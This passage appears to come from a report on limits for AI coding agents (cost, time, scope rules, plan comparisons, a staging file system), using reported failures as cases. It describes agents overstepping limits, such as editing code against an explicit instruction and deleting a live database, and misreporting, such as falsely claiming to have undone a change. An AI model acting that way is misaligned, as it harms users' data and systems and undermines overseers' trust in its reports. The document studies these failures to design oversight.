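If the developer had approved $30 with a 25% tolerance, the limit would have been $37.50. The monthly price alone was ten times that, so a forecast would have triggered an exception before the agent created anything. Even a monitor that tracked only actual charges, at $12.50 a day, would have shown them reaching the limit after three days. But a limit on the cost of the run itself would not have triggered an exception, because the run ended normally and most of the charges came later. The baseline therefore has to include the cost of whatever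 the agent leaves running.

Mittal and colleagues had a language model write short scenarios based on real posts. In one, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app and goes for coffee. After 20 minutes the agent has changed no files, and after half an hour it has used up the user's daily allowance.

With a baseline of ten minutes and a 50% tolerance, the agent would have had to stop at 15 minutes, saving about half the allowance. The forecast used for the website would not have helped, because it divides spending by the share of work done, which was zero. The software needs a separate rule for this case, such as raising an exception after five minutes without countable progress.

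In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer working on a live web service told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have undone the change when it hadn't.

Cost and time limits would not have caught this, but a scope rule would have, since software can count changes to existing lines and block the first one. The agent also crashed the live system by adding code that used a library unsuited to the service. The scope rule would have missed that because the code was new and changed no existing lines, so the developer also needed to test the result before it went live.

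In a second scenario from Mittal and colleagues, a user wants an app to stop creating two kinds of notification. The agent's plan includes a tool that the user can run later to delete the old notifications. A few minutes after the user accepts the plan, the agent runs a command that deletes everything in the live database.

The command takes moments and costs almost nothing. Only one action differs from the plan, so the distance is 1, well inside the limit of 4 suggested earlier for the website. The plan called for no deletions from live data, so a tolerance of zero deleted records would have caught the first one. To enforce that tolerance, the software would have to control the agent's access to the database, since a check afterward would only confirm the loss.

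### What each kind of limit could catch

Several of the Reddit categories correspond to some kind of limit:

| Reported failure | Share of failures | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | A time or cost limit |
| Using far more than the job deserves | 9.1% | A time or cost limit |
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 13.0% | A scope rule, if software can check the instruction |
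| Departing from the expected course | 11.5% | A comparison with the steps in the plan |
| Taking on work outside the task | 7.5% | A scope rule |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 4.2% | A standing rule for that kind of step |

Cost and time limits might catch about a quarter of the reported failures, and rules about scope at most another 36%. These estimates are rough because they rely on the category definitions rather than the individual posts.

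The figure for scope is probably too high. Tang and colleagues found agents ignoring requests to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after the user agreed. Software could check the second request fairly easily, but many instructions about how to work have no obvious unit of measurement. Most of the remaining failures on Reddit were of other kinds, such as stopping too early or giving a false account of the work. A tolerance would not catch a false account directly, and it could fail because of one if the software relied on the agent to report how much it had done.

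Permissions are a poor substitute for a scope baseline. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The agent had permission for every edit, but a task-based limit that allowed changes only to that project would have caught the extra ones. Another interviewee's agent created extra files and rewrote the project's introductory notes. If those files were inside the project, a limit on the project folder would have missed the changes, and to catch them the plan would have had to list the files the agent expected to change.

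A rule that strict would produce many exceptions over harmless edits. As an alternative, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to review. With this system, the website agent could edit extra files without asking, and the owner could reject those edits at the end. The agent would still need permission before sending an email or renting a server, because the file system can't undo those actions.
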